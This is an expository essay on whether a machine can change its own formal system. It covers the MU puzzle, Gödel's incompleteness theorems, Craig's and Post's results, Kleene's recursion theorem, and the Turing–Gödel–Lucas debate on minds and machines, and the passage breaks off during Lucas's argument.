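# Can a machine change its own formal system?

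## What is a formal system, and what changes when mathematicians switch to another?

A formal system consists of a language with exact rules for forming statements, a set of starting statements, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Gottlob Frege published the first one in 1879. Over the next fifty years, David Hilbert, Ernst Zermelo, Bertrand Russell and others wrote systems for geometry, arithmetic, set theory and, in effect, the rest of mathematics. They wanted proofs explicit enough for a person to check without understanding them, and that explicitness also lets a computer check them.

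Mathematicians often change the formal system they work in. They introduce definitions, add axioms, translate a problem into another theory, and sometimes change the logic or accept a different kind of answer. Can a machine do this without a programmer writing each new system for it? These changes differ a good deal from one another, and the differences are easiest to see in a very small system.

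### The parts of a formal system

The logician Solomon Feferman gives the modern definition of a formal system in *Gödel’s incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*. To specify the system's language, one lists its basic symbols and states which finite strings of them are meaningful. The *sentences* are the strings that make a complete claim. Some sentences serve as *axioms*, and a *rule of inference* leads from sentences one already has to a new one. A *proof* is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A *theorem* is the last sentence of a proof.

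In a formal system, a finite, mechanical procedure must be able to settle whether a string is a sentence, whether a sentence is an axiom, and whether a step obeys a rule. Such a procedure can therefore also settle whether a sequence of lines is a proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out. Proof assistants rely on this to check proofs by computer. Lean, the proof assistant in which AI systems wrote many of their proofs in 2026, uses a fixed type theory (a logic in which every expression has a declared type) as its language, and a small program, the *kernel*, checks every proof against the theory's rules. The person or language model that finds a proof can be quite unreliable, because the kernel rejects any wrong step.

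In *The Sources of Certainty in Computation and Formal Systems*, the computer scientist Michael O'Donnell (1999) suggests "contentual" as the opposite of "formal", because a formal system deals with the shapes of strings and leaves out their meaning. The word misleads people who take its opposite to be "casual". His example has four symbols, 0, 1, = and ↑. One may start with the same string on both sides of the equals sign, and then replace 0↑ by 1, replace 1↑ by ↑0, and replace ↑ by 1 when it comes directly after the equals sign. Starting from 11↑ = 11↑, these rules give 11↑ = 1↑0, then 11↑ = ↑00, then 11↑ = 100. Anyone who reads binary can see this as 3 + 1 = 4, although the rules don't mention numbers.

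### The MU puzzle

Hofstadter (1994), in *The MU-puzzle*, a chapter of his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, uses a system that does not even look like mathematics. Its strings contain only the letters M, I and U. The one axiom is MI. There are four rules, in which x stands for any string:

- Rule I: if a string ends in I, one may add a U at the end.
- Rule II: from Mx, one may make Mxx.
- Rule III: where III occurs in a string, one may put U in its place.
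- Rule IV: where UU occurs in a string, one may drop it.

The rules apply in one direction only. Here is a derivation of MUIIU: MI, MII (rule II), MIIII (rule II), MIIIIU (rule I), MUIU (rule III), MUIUUIU (rule II), MUIIU (rule IV). The puzzle is whether one can derive MU.

One way to find out whether MU is a theorem is to apply every rule to the axiom, then every rule to the results, and so on. The first round yields two new theorems, MIU and MII, the second yields three, and the third yields five. Every theorem appears eventually, so if MU is a theorem, this search will find it. If MU is not a theorem, the search runs forever without showing that it will fail. Hofstadter gives an even plainer case in which a computer is told to list theorems until it reaches the string U. It would run forever, although a person soon notices that every theorem starts with M.

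We can rule out MU by counting I's, though not by looking at its first letter. The axiom MI has one I. Rules I and IV add or remove only U's, so they don't change the count. Rule II doubles it, and Rule III lowers it by three. When the count is divided by 3, the remainder starts at 1. Doubling the count turns a remainder of 1 into 2, and a remainder of 2 into 1 (because 4 leaves 1). Subtracting three doesn't change the remainder. So the remainder is always 1 or 2, and the count is never a multiple of 3. MU has zero I's, and zero is a multiple of 3, so MU can't be derived.

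The same idea goes beyond the puzzle and identifies all the theorems, which are exactly the strings of one M followed by I's and U's in which the number of I's is not a multiple of 3. Checking a string against this description is a *decision procedure*, a test that always finishes and gives the right answer, and it replaces the endless list of theorems.

The argument about remainders is made outside the MIU system, which has no string that means "multiple of 3". Logicians call work inside a system the *object level* and reasoning about the system the *meta-level*, but these terms are relative to the system. If we write 3 for M, 1 for I and 0 for U, the axiom becomes 31, rule I becomes "multiply a number ending in 1 by ten", and the puzzle becomes whether one can get from 31 to 30 using the four corresponding arithmetical operations. A formal system for arithmetic can express that question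 and prove the answer, so reasoning at the meta-level for MIU can be at the object level for arithmetic.

### Interpreters and the universal machine

An *interpreter* is a program that reads expressions of a formal language and carries out what the rules prescribe. Interpreters for MIU and for O'Donnell's system of binary counting each take a few lines of code, but the code differs, so it might seem that every new formal system needs a new machine, or at least someone to write a new interpreter.

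Alan Turing showed in 1936 that switching to another formal system does not require a new machine. His idealized computer, the Turing machine, has a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of instructions. Since the table is a finite list of symbols, one can write it on a tape. In a passage that *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* reproduces, Turing described "a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence". This *universal machine* reads another machine's table as data and does, step by step, what that other machine would do. A universal system can also be very simple. O'Donnell describes the combinator calculus, which has two symbols, S and K, and two rules: K*xy* becomes *x*, and S*xyz* becomes *xz*(*yz*). Those rules are enough to compute whatever any other formal system can compute.

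Formal systems and machines are two descriptions of one thing, and Feferman argues this in both directions. Given a formal system, we can assign a number to every finite string of its symbols. A program can then go through the numbers in order, check whether each one encodes a proof, and if so print the proof's last line. It eventually prints every theorem and nothing else, so logicians call the set of theorems *computably enumerable*. In the other direction, given any program that prints strings, we can keep the strings that are sentences and add whatever follows from them by logic, which gives the set of theorems of some formal system. Kurt Gödel came to define a formal system as "any mechanical procedure for producing formulas".

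### Five ways to change the game

A player stuck on the MU puzzle can respond in five ways, all of which mathematicians have used. She can let T abbreviate III, which shortens some strings but doesn't let her derive any new ones. She can add MIII as a second axiom and get MU in one step by rule III. She can translate the strings into numbers and treat the puzzle as a problem in arithmetic. She can change rule III so that it applies to II, then derive MII and turn it into MU. Or she can stop looking for a derivation and accept a proof that none exists.

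Mathematicians can extend a formal system by adding definitions. In 1801, Carl Friedrich Gauss introduced the sign ≡ for congruence: 17 ≡ 5 (mod 12), because 17 and 5 differ by a multiple of 12. *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, by the number theorist Akshay Venkatesh, recounts that Gauss chose the sign for its likeness to =, since congruences behave so much like equations. A defined sign can always be replaced by its definition. In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931), Gödel writes *x* ≡ *y* (mod *n*) in plain arithmetic: there is a *z* such that *x* = *y* + *z*·*n* or *y* = *x* + *z*·*n*. He remarks that definitions only shorten the text and are "in principle superfluous". A system with added definitions is a *conservative extension* of the old one, meaning that it has no new theorems in the old language. Definitions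 are still useful in practice. Venkatesh replaces whole numbers by their remainders almost by reflex, and he argues that notions like this one let limited human minds hold large arguments.

**Axioms.** In 1904 Zermelo made explicit a principle that others had used without comment: given any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to pick one member from each. A number of his colleagues objected to this principle, called the axiom of choice. Gödel later proved that if the other standard axioms of set theory, known as Zermelo–Fraenkel or ZF, are consistent, they remain so when the axiom of choice is added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, he proved the same of the continuum hypothesis, which states that every infinite set of points on a line is the same size as either the whole numbers or the entire line. In 1963 Paul Cohen proved that if ZF is consistent,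 one cannot prove the axiom of choice from it, nor the continuum hypothesis even with choice added. These extensions are therefore not conservative, meaning that they have theorems in the old language that the old system lacks. Mathematicians adopted the axiom of choice almost universally but did not adopt the continuum hypothesis, although the two have much the same formal status, so a proof from the earlier axioms can't explain the difference.

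**Translation.** René Descartes turned points into pairs of numbers and lines into equations. Three centuries later, Alfred Tarski found a decision procedure for the elementary algebra of the real numbers. Because elementary geometry translates into that algebra, the procedure also settles every question of elementary geometry. Logicians call such a translation an *interpretation* of one theory in another if it turns every theorem of the first into a theorem of the second. If the second theory is free of contradiction, so is the first, which means the geometry is consistent if the algebra is. The two theories can still differ in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a simple theory of ancestors that can be interpreted in arithmetic, although ancestors are not numbers.

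**Rules of inference.** There are irrational numbers *a* and *b* such that *a* to the power *b* is rational. To prove this, consider √2 to the power √2. If it is rational, take *a* = *b* = √2. If it is irrational, take that number as *a* and √2 as *b*, and the result is 2. The argument does not show which pair works. From 1908 on, the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer rejected arguments of this form because they use the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. He held that one may assert "A or not-A" only with a way to establish one of the two. The logic without that law is called *intuitionistic*, and the older logic is called *classical*. Every intuitionistic proof is also a classical proof, but some classical proofs are not intuitionistic.

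The dispute between Brouwer and Hilbert was never cleanly resolved. The historian Jeremy Gray relates that Brouwer withdrew and that his ally Hermann Weyl found he needed classical analysis for his own research. In 1933 Gödel showed that classical arithmetic translates into intuitionistic arithmetic, so a contradiction in the classical system would produce one in the intuitionistic system. For arithmetic, Brouwer's stricter rules therefore offer no extra protection against contradiction. The distinction between rules and axioms is also partly a matter of convention, since one can write excluded middle as a logical axiom. Similarly, Lean's own rules are compatible with intuitionistic logic, and classical reasoning enters through an axiom of choice.

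Mathematicians can change a system's rules without changing what follows from its axioms. Venkatesh cites the logician John Robinson, who observed in 1965 that each step in a proof had always been small enough for a person to grasp in one act of thought, and that a computer does not need this limit. Robinson designed a rule with much larger steps, which left the theorems the same but made the proofs very hard to read.

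Mathematicians can change their standard of success, meaning what they accept as a solution to a problem, without changing their language, axioms or rules. For centuries people looked for a formula that solves fifth-degree equations by means of roots, as the familiar formula does for second-degree equations. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists, and mathematicians took the problem as solved. In *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert (1900) groups this problem with squaring the circle and proving Euclid's axiom of parallels, and says that all three had found rigorous solutions, "although in another sense than that originally intended". He thought every mathematician shared the conviction, which nobody had proved, that every definite problem admits either an answer or a proof that the answer sought is impossible. A kernel can't judge a change in this standard, because it checks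 whether a proof reaches a stated theorem, not which theorem would settle the problem.

### Gödel's two theorems

*The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (2026), a historical note from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, traces how the publication of Russell's paradox made consistency an urgent concern for Hilbert. Early set theory let any property define a set, so it allowed a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. That set is a member of itself exactly if it is not, which is a contradiction. In standard logic, a single contradiction makes every sentence a theorem, which leaves the system worthless. Hilbert therefore wanted to prove, by the most modest means possible, that the systems mathematicians relied on could never produce a contradiction.

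Gödel's theorems of 1931 stood in the way. They concern any consistent formal system F in which one can do a certain amount of arithmetic:

- First theorem: there are sentences in the language of F that one can neither prove nor disprove in F.
- Second theorem: one cannot prove in F that F is consistent.

The proof uses the same trick as the numerical version of the MU puzzle. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that "this sentence has a proof in F" becomes a claim about numbers, which can be expressed in F. He then built a sentence G that is provably equivalent in F to the claim that G has no proof in F. If F is consistent, G has no proof in F, so G is true. Gödel wrote that the undecidable sentence "turns out to be decided by metamathematical considerations". As with MU, we learn something by reasoning about the system that we could not learn from any derivation in it.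 But unlike the question about MU, which cannot be stated in MIU, G is an ordinary sentence about whole numbers in F's own language.

For the second theorem, Gödel observed that the argument just given can be carried out inside F, so "if F is consistent, then G" is a theorem of F. If the consistency of F were also a theorem, G would be one too, but G has no proof in F.

The first theorem does not show that some truths are beyond all proof, though people often read it that way. A sentence with no proof in F has a very short proof once it is added to F as an axiom, and Gödel noted that his undecidable sentences become decidable once one adds variables of a higher type, which range over classes of the system's classes. The enlarged system then has an undecidable sentence of its own, and so does every further extension, as long as it is consistent and a machine can still recognize its axioms.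 Switching to intuitionistic logic does not avoid the result. The theorem does not apply to some weaker theories, including Tarski's geometry and the arithmetic of addition without multiplication.

A reasoner that keeps to one consistent system with enough arithmetic can never settle some questions in that system's language. New definitions will not help, because definitions are conservative. To settle those questions, the reasoner has to change systems and accept something that its present system does not prove. If its present system F could prove the consistency of a stronger system containing F, then F could also prove its own consistency, because any contradiction in F would be a contradiction in the stronger system. The second theorem rules this out, so the grounds for trusting the stronger system have to come from somewhere other than a proof in F.

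## Does a machine that rewrites its rules still follow one fixed rule?

Suppose a program starts with a consistent system for arithmetic, T₀, and adds the axiom that T₀ is consistent to get T₁. It then adds the axiom that T₁ is consistent to get T₂, and so on. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T₀ cannot prove that T₀ is consistent, but T₁ can, so the program does change systems. But the program's own text never changes. Has the program left its original system, or has it only carried out a longer set of instructions?

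### The fixed-frame objection

Andreas Keller (2025), in the essay series *Creativistic Philosophy*, argues that an algorithm cannot extend itself. He starts from a table in which each row lists the answers of one computable yes/no test for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Reversing every answer on the diagonal gives a new computable test that differs from each row in at least one place. One can therefore extend any such table that a program can list. But Keller holds that somebody outside the algorithm has to do it, because "formal systems cannot and do not develop". His reason, following Kurt Ammon, is that an algorithm cannot produce a reference to itself as a whole. If it could, it would apply the diagonal construction to itself and add the result. He compares the algorithm to a tourist who sees the landscape from a vantage point but has to climb higher to see the vantage point itself. In the next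 essay, Keller applies the argument to all current AI models, though he allows that a system might refer to some part of itself.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, reach a similar conclusion without the diagonal argument. They argue that a programmer must give a program a precise *ontology*, which specifies the kinds of objects it deals with, their properties, and the permitted operations, and that the program can then only produce combinations of these. Their example is an engine block that someone uses as a paperweight. A planning program can work out that the block would also crack coconuts if the program's data include the block's hard, sharp corners, the fact that coconuts are breakable, and a rule about hitting breakable things against sharp corners. Without these it cannot, because no use of an object follows logically from another. They liken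 a program's world to LEGO bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways, and a person's world to the same bricks plus sticky tape and a cutter. Jaeger still defended a fundamental difference between organisms and machines in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026).

Roli and colleagues argue that even when a neural network finds categories nobody gave it, the training setup and the function that scores its performance implicitly fix those categories, and people choose both.

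I think most of the disagreement is hidden in the word "implicitly".

Whether a program can produce only what is already implicit in it depends on what "implicit" means. If whatever a program eventually produces counts as implicit, then no program can produce anything new. If "implicit" means that a programmer had to list the possibilities, the claim is false for formal systems, because the two rules of the combinator calculus are enough to build an interpreter for every formal system, including those nobody has thought of. Representing physical things, such as coconuts, is harder because the program also has to connect its symbols to the world.

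### Collapsing the sequence into one system

The broad reading of "implicit" has an exact mathematical counterpart. Suppose a program receives no input while it runs, passes through T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and never drops a theorem. One can then collapse the whole sequence into a single formal system:

1. Each Tₙ is a formal system, so some program lists its theorems. The outer program, which produces the systems, also produces these listing programs.
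2. Run the listing programs in turns: one step of the program for T₀, then two steps each for T₀ and T₁, then three each for T₀, T₁ and T₂. Every theorem of every stage appears after a finite time, so the total is computably enumerable.
3. Nothing that follows from the total is missing. A proof uses finitely many premises, and since each system contains the one before, some single stage has them all and proves the conclusion too.
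4. Choose axioms for the total in such a way that a machine can recognize them.

In the last step, we can't simply call every listed sentence an axiom, because anyone checking a sentence against the list might wait forever for it to appear. William Craig solved this problem in 1953, and *Craig's Theorem*, by Jeffrey Ketland, gives the short proof. Craig replaced the *n*th sentence on the list with *n* copies of it joined by "and". If the third sentence is 2 + 2 = 4, the third axiom is "2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 4". Repeating a sentence doesn't change what follows from it, so the theorems stay the same. To test whether a sentence is an axiom, we count the copies, run the list up to that number, and compare the repeated sentence with the one at that position. The test always finishes, even if the repeated sentence itself contains "and", because there are only finitely many ways to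 count the copies.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to the combined system, so if the system is consistent, there is a sentence of arithmetic that no stage proves or disproves. A cleverer method of choosing the next axiom would leave a different sentence undecided.

The combined system has little other use, however. Philosophers of science once hoped to use Craig's trick to remove unobservable entities from physical theories while keeping the observable predictions. Ketland reports the objections that the new theory is parasitic on the old one and that it has infinitely many peculiar axioms that explain nothing. Hartry Field called the method "bizarre trickery". The same complaint applies to the combined system, because one has to run the self-extending program and see what it lists to recognize an axiom. The switches between systems are also still real, since a kernel for T₀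 would reject proofs that a kernel for T₁ accepts, and a reasoner confined to T₀ cannot prove the axiom that T₁ adds.

Enlarging the language can reduce the axioms to a finite number. A posting to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, *finite axiomatisation*, outlines how Stephen Kleene did this for any computably enumerable theory that has only infinite models. New predicates express a little arithmetic and a notion of truth for the old language, and a further axiom states that all the axioms of the old theory are true. For a self-extending machine, that axiom would amount to "everything this program ever adopts is true", which is a strong assumption to make in advance.

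Craig's trick also assumes that the logic stays the same. *Craig's Trick and a Non-Sequential System for the Lambek Calculus* (Kuznetsov, Lugovaya and Ryzhova, 2018) proves that the trick fails for the Lambek calculus, a logic that linguists use to describe grammar, because some computably enumerable theories over that logic have no decidable set of axioms. If a machine changes its rules of inference, a single program can instead list all the true claims of the form "Tₙ proves *s*", whatever logic each stage uses, because these are claims about what a program prints.

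In *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (1944), the logician Emil Post described a single process that lists every true claim of the form "system B generates the number *n*", for every possible B. The list covers every formal system a machine could switch to, so it doesn't limit which systems the machine can use, but it also doesn't help in choosing among them.

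### Computing the step outside

Keller's diagonal construction is a routine procedure, and Post showed that a machine can use a similar one to find a truth that a given system does not prove. He worked with rules for rewriting strings, but the argument is easier to follow with programs that print whole numbers. All such programs can be listed as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Let F be a formal system that proves some claims of the form "Pₖ never prints *n*", and suppose everything it proves is true.

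Suppose a program D goes through the theorems of F and prints *n* whenever F proves "Pₙ never prints *n*". Since D is a program, it is on the list, say as number *d*. If F proved "P_d never prints *d*", D would print *d*, and F would have proved a falsehood. So F does not prove this claim. But D prints *d* only if F proves the claim, so D never prints *d*, and the claim is true.

Given the axioms and rules of F, a machine can write out D, look up its number, and state the missing claim. It can then add the claim as an axiom and repeat the procedure on the larger system. Logicians call a set *productive* if it allows this kind of step, in which a computable function takes any program that lists only members of the set and returns a member that the program leaves out. The true claims "Pₖ never prints *n*" form a productive set. Post called a computably enumerable set *creative* if everything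 outside it forms a productive set. The false claims, in which Pₖ does print *n*, form a creative set.

Post also considered what happens if the machine keeps going. The procedure yields one new truth after another, and a program can list the whole infinite series. Applying the procedure to that list yields a truth outside it, and the process goes on "into the constructive transfinite". Yet any mechanical way of organizing these repetitions produces a computably enumerable set, and the procedure then yields something outside that set as well. Post concluded that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative". He also saw a limit in the same results, and De Mol (2016), in *Formalism. The Success(es) of a Failure*, quotes his remark that the creativeness of human mathematics has a "counterpart inescapable limitation", namely the problems that no finite procedure solves.

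Post pointed out that the function returns a number for any program, but the result is guaranteed only if the program lists nothing false, and no general method can check this. A machine that relies on this procedure and starts from an unsound system may therefore add a false axiom.

The other restriction is that a machine can't extend its system endlessly on some subjects. Post built a set S by running all the programs in turns and adding the first number greater than 2*i* that each program Pᵢ prints. Only the programs before Pₙ can contribute numbers up to 2*n*, so more than half of those numbers stay out, and infinitely many numbers are not in S. But every program that prints infinitely many different numbers contributes one to S, so no such program can list only numbers outside S. A sound formal system can therefore prove "*k* is not in S" for only finitely many *k*, although infinitely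 many such claims are true. By the collapse argument, this also holds for an endless computable sequence of sound extensions taken together.

In a later essay, Keller (2026) accepts that a fixed method can produce some extensions, and denies only that one algorithm can produce all of them and integrate them automatically. Post's results support this narrower claim, but not the earlier claim that every extension has to come from outside.

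### Can a program refer to itself?

Keller's reason for the stronger claim was that an algorithm cannot refer to itself as a whole. This conflicts with Kleene's 1938 theorem, now called the second recursion theorem. It states that for any computable procedure *f* that takes a program's text and an input, there is a program *z* that, on input *x*, does exactly what *f* does with *z*'s own text and *x*. In symbols, *z*(*x*) = *f*(*z*, *x*). Yiannis Moschovakis gives a one-line proof in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (2010). The steps in full are as follows.

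Let S(*p*, *y*) be the text of program *p* with the value *y* built in as its first input. Producing this text takes only simple editing. Let *e* be a program that takes two inputs, *t* and *x*, and computes *f*(S(*t*, *t*), *x*). Let *z* = S(*e*, *e*), which is *e* with its own text built in as the first input. Running *z* on *x* means running *e* on *e* and *x*, which gives *f*(S(*e*, *e*), *x*) = *f*(*z*, *x*).

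The text that *z* obtains is complete. Moschovakis uses the theorem to construct a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and prints its own complete description. He also uses it to prove John Myhill's 1955 result that every creative set is as hard to decide as any computably enumerable set can be.

A program can obtain its whole text and apply Post's procedure to it, but if it adds the resulting claim to its own output, that claim is false. Suppose a program lists claims of the form "Pₖ never prints *n*", constructs D from its own complete output, and then adds "P_d never prints *d*" to that output. D prints *d* as soon as this claim appears, which makes it false.

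A program can avoid the error by applying the procedure to an earlier version of itself, one without the new claim. The larger program that results can be sound if the earlier version was. A self-extending machine would have to work this way, with each version supplying the material for the next. Keller could reply that each version is only a part of the whole process, and he has already allowed reference to parts. That is a fair reply, but it changes the claim. The machine can replace the system in which it is currently reasoning, but no program can list a truth that is missing from everything it will ever list, because listing the truth would include it.

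### Withdrawing axioms

The collapse argument assumes that the machine never withdraws a theorem it has listed. But mathematicians sometimes withdraw axioms, as they did after Russell's paradox, and a machine could too.

Hilary Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, studied procedures that may change their answer any finite number of times. The last answer must be correct, but there may be no way to tell that it is the last. E. Mark Gold defined the same kind of computation in the same issue of the journal. For example, to find out whether a program ever prints the number 7, such a procedure can answer "no", run the program, and change its answer to "yes" if 7 appears. It changes its answer at most once and always ends with the right one, although no ordinary procedure can settle all questions of this kind.

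Putnam showed that trial and error settles exactly those questions that an ordinary program could settle if it could also look up whether any given program ever prints a given number. If there is a fixed limit on how many times the machine can change its answer, the method reaches only the sets that can be built from computably enumerable sets with "and", "or" and "not". Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, showed that taking limits of successive answers any finite number of times yields every function definable in arithmetic. But a machine can't carry out a limit of limits by the same trial and error, because it would need the final answers of the inner process and can't determine when it has them.

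A machine can even get around Gödel's first theorem by trial and error. It starts with a consistent system F and a list of all the sentences in F's language. It goes down the list and accepts each sentence provisionally, while searching for a contradiction with F and the sentences accepted earlier. If it finds one, it accepts the sentence's negation instead and reconsiders everything after it. Each sentence changes status only finitely often, and the sentences that stay accepted form a consistent theory that proves or refutes every sentence in the language. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply because no program can list the axioms of this theory, and Craig's trick fails for the same reason.

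This does escape the collapse into a single formal system, but it has serious drawbacks. The machine can never certify that an axiom is permanent, so it may later drop the axioms that a proof relies on. The surviving theory can also be wrong. If "F is inconsistent" comes early enough on the list, the machine accepts it and never drops it, because by Gödel's second theorem adding that false sentence to F produces no contradiction. The machine also still follows one program throughout, so a complete log of its work, with entries such as "accepted this sentence at step 500", is computably enumerable.

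### Input from the world

The collapse argument also assumes that the outer program runs without input. A program could instead toss a coin repeatedly and, after each toss, add the axiom "toss *n* was heads" or "toss *n* was tails". With probability 1, no program without input could produce the same infinite sequence, so the theorems are not computably enumerable. A machine can therefore escape the collapse easily, though in this example it gains only facts about the coin.

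Roli and colleagues consider a robot that has to open a coconut and has only the engine block to use. Its random movements may reveal that the block is hard and sharp, but nothing indicates that these properties matter and the block's position does not. If opening the nut takes several such discoveries, the robot gets no sign that it is making progress, and success is "blind luck over some unknown time scale". This is a good argument against unguided search, but a weaker one against a machine that can use what it has already learned to decide what to try. Roli and colleagues deny that AI systems have a history of internal organization from which actions could arise. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, objects that a language model's trained weights and the text it is working on are such a history. That answers the point about memory, but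 not their claim that designers still choose the standard for success in training.

Mathematical input can also come from physical measurements. Keller mentions a proof that no general procedure determines whether a quantum system has a spectral gap, a gap between its lowest energy level and the next one up. Measuring such a system doesn't yet give a machine anything it could not compute, because a laboratory measures finite samples with finite precision, and the machine would still need a reason to treat the reading as an answer to the mathematical question.

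At any given moment, a machine has received only a finite amount of input. Someone with a record of that input could build it into a program that needs no input and passes through the same systems up to that point. Such a program can be written only afterwards, so it doesn't show that the original programmer had supplied those systems. If a mathematician types in a new axiom, the machine has been extended from outside, as Keller describes. But mathematicians also learn axioms from teachers and books, so if they can do something a machine cannot, receiving input does not explain the difference.

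## Do mathematicians do something here that no machine can?

Mathematicians can move to a stronger formal system without following any rule that tells them which one to choose. In 1936 Turing described a case where this might matter, an infinite string of 0s and 1s in which the *n*th digit records whether the *n*th machine would go on printing digits forever. No machine can compute the whole string, but Turing thought it possible, "so far as we know at present", that people could work out as many digits as they liked if they kept inventing new methods. Kurt Gödel, the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose all came to believe that the mathematical mind surpasses every machine, but Turing, who knew the same theorems, drew a different conclusion.

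### Turing's many machines

*The Mathematical Objection* (Copeland, 2008) quotes letters that Turing wrote around 1940 to the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman. Newman had written that he could hardly see what formal logic was about if not proofs that a machine can check. Turing asked whether he had one fixed machine in mind. If so, mathematicians would have to accept that they could never solve some problems. If Newman allowed for various machines, Turing saw no difficulty: "One imagines different machines allowing different sets of proofs". By choosing a suitable machine, one can bring provability as close to truth as one likes. Turing added that choosing the machine requires intuition, as does going straight for the proof.

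In what Copeland calls the *multi-machine picture*, a mind is equivalent to some Turing machine at each stage of its development, but to different machines at different stages. Suppose a mathematician works in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. In terms of the theorems she can prove, she is equivalent to a machine that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic. When she accepts a new axiom, she becomes equivalent to a machine that lists more theorems.

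Turing doesn't explain in the letters how she makes the switch. After the war he wrote about learning instead of intuition. In a 1947 lecture he proposed letting a machine change its own instructions until they had "altered out of all recognition". In a lecture from about 1951 he recommended a random element, and called the danger of mistakes "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to hit on new methods. His biographer Andrew Hodges believes Turing gave up the idea of uncomputable intuition around 1941, while breaking codes at Bletchley Park. Copeland finds no evidence of this in the texts. He quotes Peter Hilton, a colleague of Turing's at Bletchley, who said that if Turing's thinking did change so much, "he concealed the fact very effectively".

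If the sequence of machines is computable, so that one program determines every switch, then by the collapse argument a single machine can do the work of the whole sequence. Gödel made the same point to the logician Hao Wang. Copeland argues that the sequence is not computable if mathematicians could eventually settle every question. He suggests that Turing might have named randomness as the source of the uncomputability. Random choices can make the sequence uncomputable, but they can't guarantee a correct answer to every question. If a coin-tossing machine gave the right answers however the coins fell, replacing every toss with "heads" would produce an ordinary machine that gives the same answers.

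### The mathematical objection

Turing himself stated the case against machine intelligence in a 1948 report to Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Any machine used to decide which theorems are true will sometimes fail to answer if no wrong results are tolerated, but human intelligence seems able to find "methods of ever-increasing power". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he gave an example in which a machine receives a description of a second machine, related to it in a fairly simple way, and must say whether the second will ever answer "Yes" to any question. The first machine answers wrongly or not at all.

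His short reply was that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He didn't think this was enough to dismiss the objection. He added that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone them all. Some people might be cleverer than any given machine, but "there might be other machines cleverer again". This fits the multi-machine picture, since a mathematician who proves something that machine M can't prove has shown that she is not M, but she may still be some other machine.

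The limit stated in 1948 also applies only to a machine that never makes mistakes, and mathematicians do make them.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel claimed less than Lucas and Penrose later did. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, explains Gödel's argument using three collections of sentences. T contains all mathematical truths. K contains everything that an idealized human mathematician could prove with unlimited time and paper. F contains the theorems of some formal system or, equivalently, the output of some machine. The argument assumes that K contains only truths.

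1. Suppose that some machine lists exactly K, so that F = K.
2. Everything in K is true, so F is consistent, and "F is consistent" is a true sentence about whole numbers.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, that sentence is not in F, so it is not in K. Its negation is false, so it is not in K either.
4. There is therefore a question about whole numbers that no human proof could ever settle.

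So either no machine lists exactly what mathematicians can prove, or some questions are *absolutely undecidable*, or both. Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Feferman points out that it rests on the tacit assumption that the mind is consistent. An inconsistent mind could prove every sentence, so a trivial machine that prints every sentence would match it.

Koellner (2022) notes in *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability* that Gödel's theorems do not themselves supply an absolutely undecidable question. A stronger system can settle what a given system leaves open, and somebody who trusts a series of such systems can prove more than any one of them. That doesn't show that she can prove more than every machine, because one machine could combine all the systems. Gödel accepted that a single machine might produce exactly K, the set of statements people can prove.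 People could then never know with mathematical certainty that all its output was correct, and they would mistake their inability to understand their own minds for a sign that those minds were inexhaustible.

To conclude that the mind is not a machine, one must also assume that no question is absolutely undecidable. Hilbert and Gödel were both convinced of this, but neither could prove it. Gödel also wanted to conclude that the mind is more than the brain. Sieg (2006) shows in *On mind & Turing's machines* that this requires two further premises: that the brain is a machine with finitely many parts, and that all such machines are Turing machines. Sieg doubts that a brain has a fixed program the way a particular Turing machine does.

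Wrigley (2019), in *Axiomatization and Incompleteness in Arithmetic and Set Theory*, rejects the premise that people can settle every question. To settle all of arithmetic by adopting one stronger system after another, a person would have to keep choosing correctly how to continue the series beyond its finite stages. Wrigley sees no good reason to think people can do this, and concludes that some truths of arithmetic are absolutely undecidable. Nobody could recognize an example, because knowing that the sentence was true would require a proof that doesn't exist.

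In a note from 1972, Gödel objected that Turing had overlooked the mind's constant development. He argued that a mind might have finitely many states at each stage while their number grows without limit over time. According to Sieg, one of his examples was the search for ever stronger axioms of infinity, which assert the existence of larger and larger sets. Gödel admitted that this was not yet a well-defined procedure. Turing had in fact discussed development at length in his letters and post-war lectures, which Gödel had presumably not seen. They actually disagreed about whether the development could be mechanical, and Turing proposed a machine that learns. Sieg, in *Gödel’s Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, nevertheless finds common ground, because Turing admitted that going beyond a particular formal theory takes non-mechanical steps of intuition.

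### Lucas and the need for consistency

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argued that the first half of the disjunction is true:

1. Somebody proposes a machine as a complete model of the mind. The machine corresponds to a formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine can't produce F's Gödel sentence G as true.
3. A person can see that G is true.
4. The machine is therefore not a complete model of the mind.

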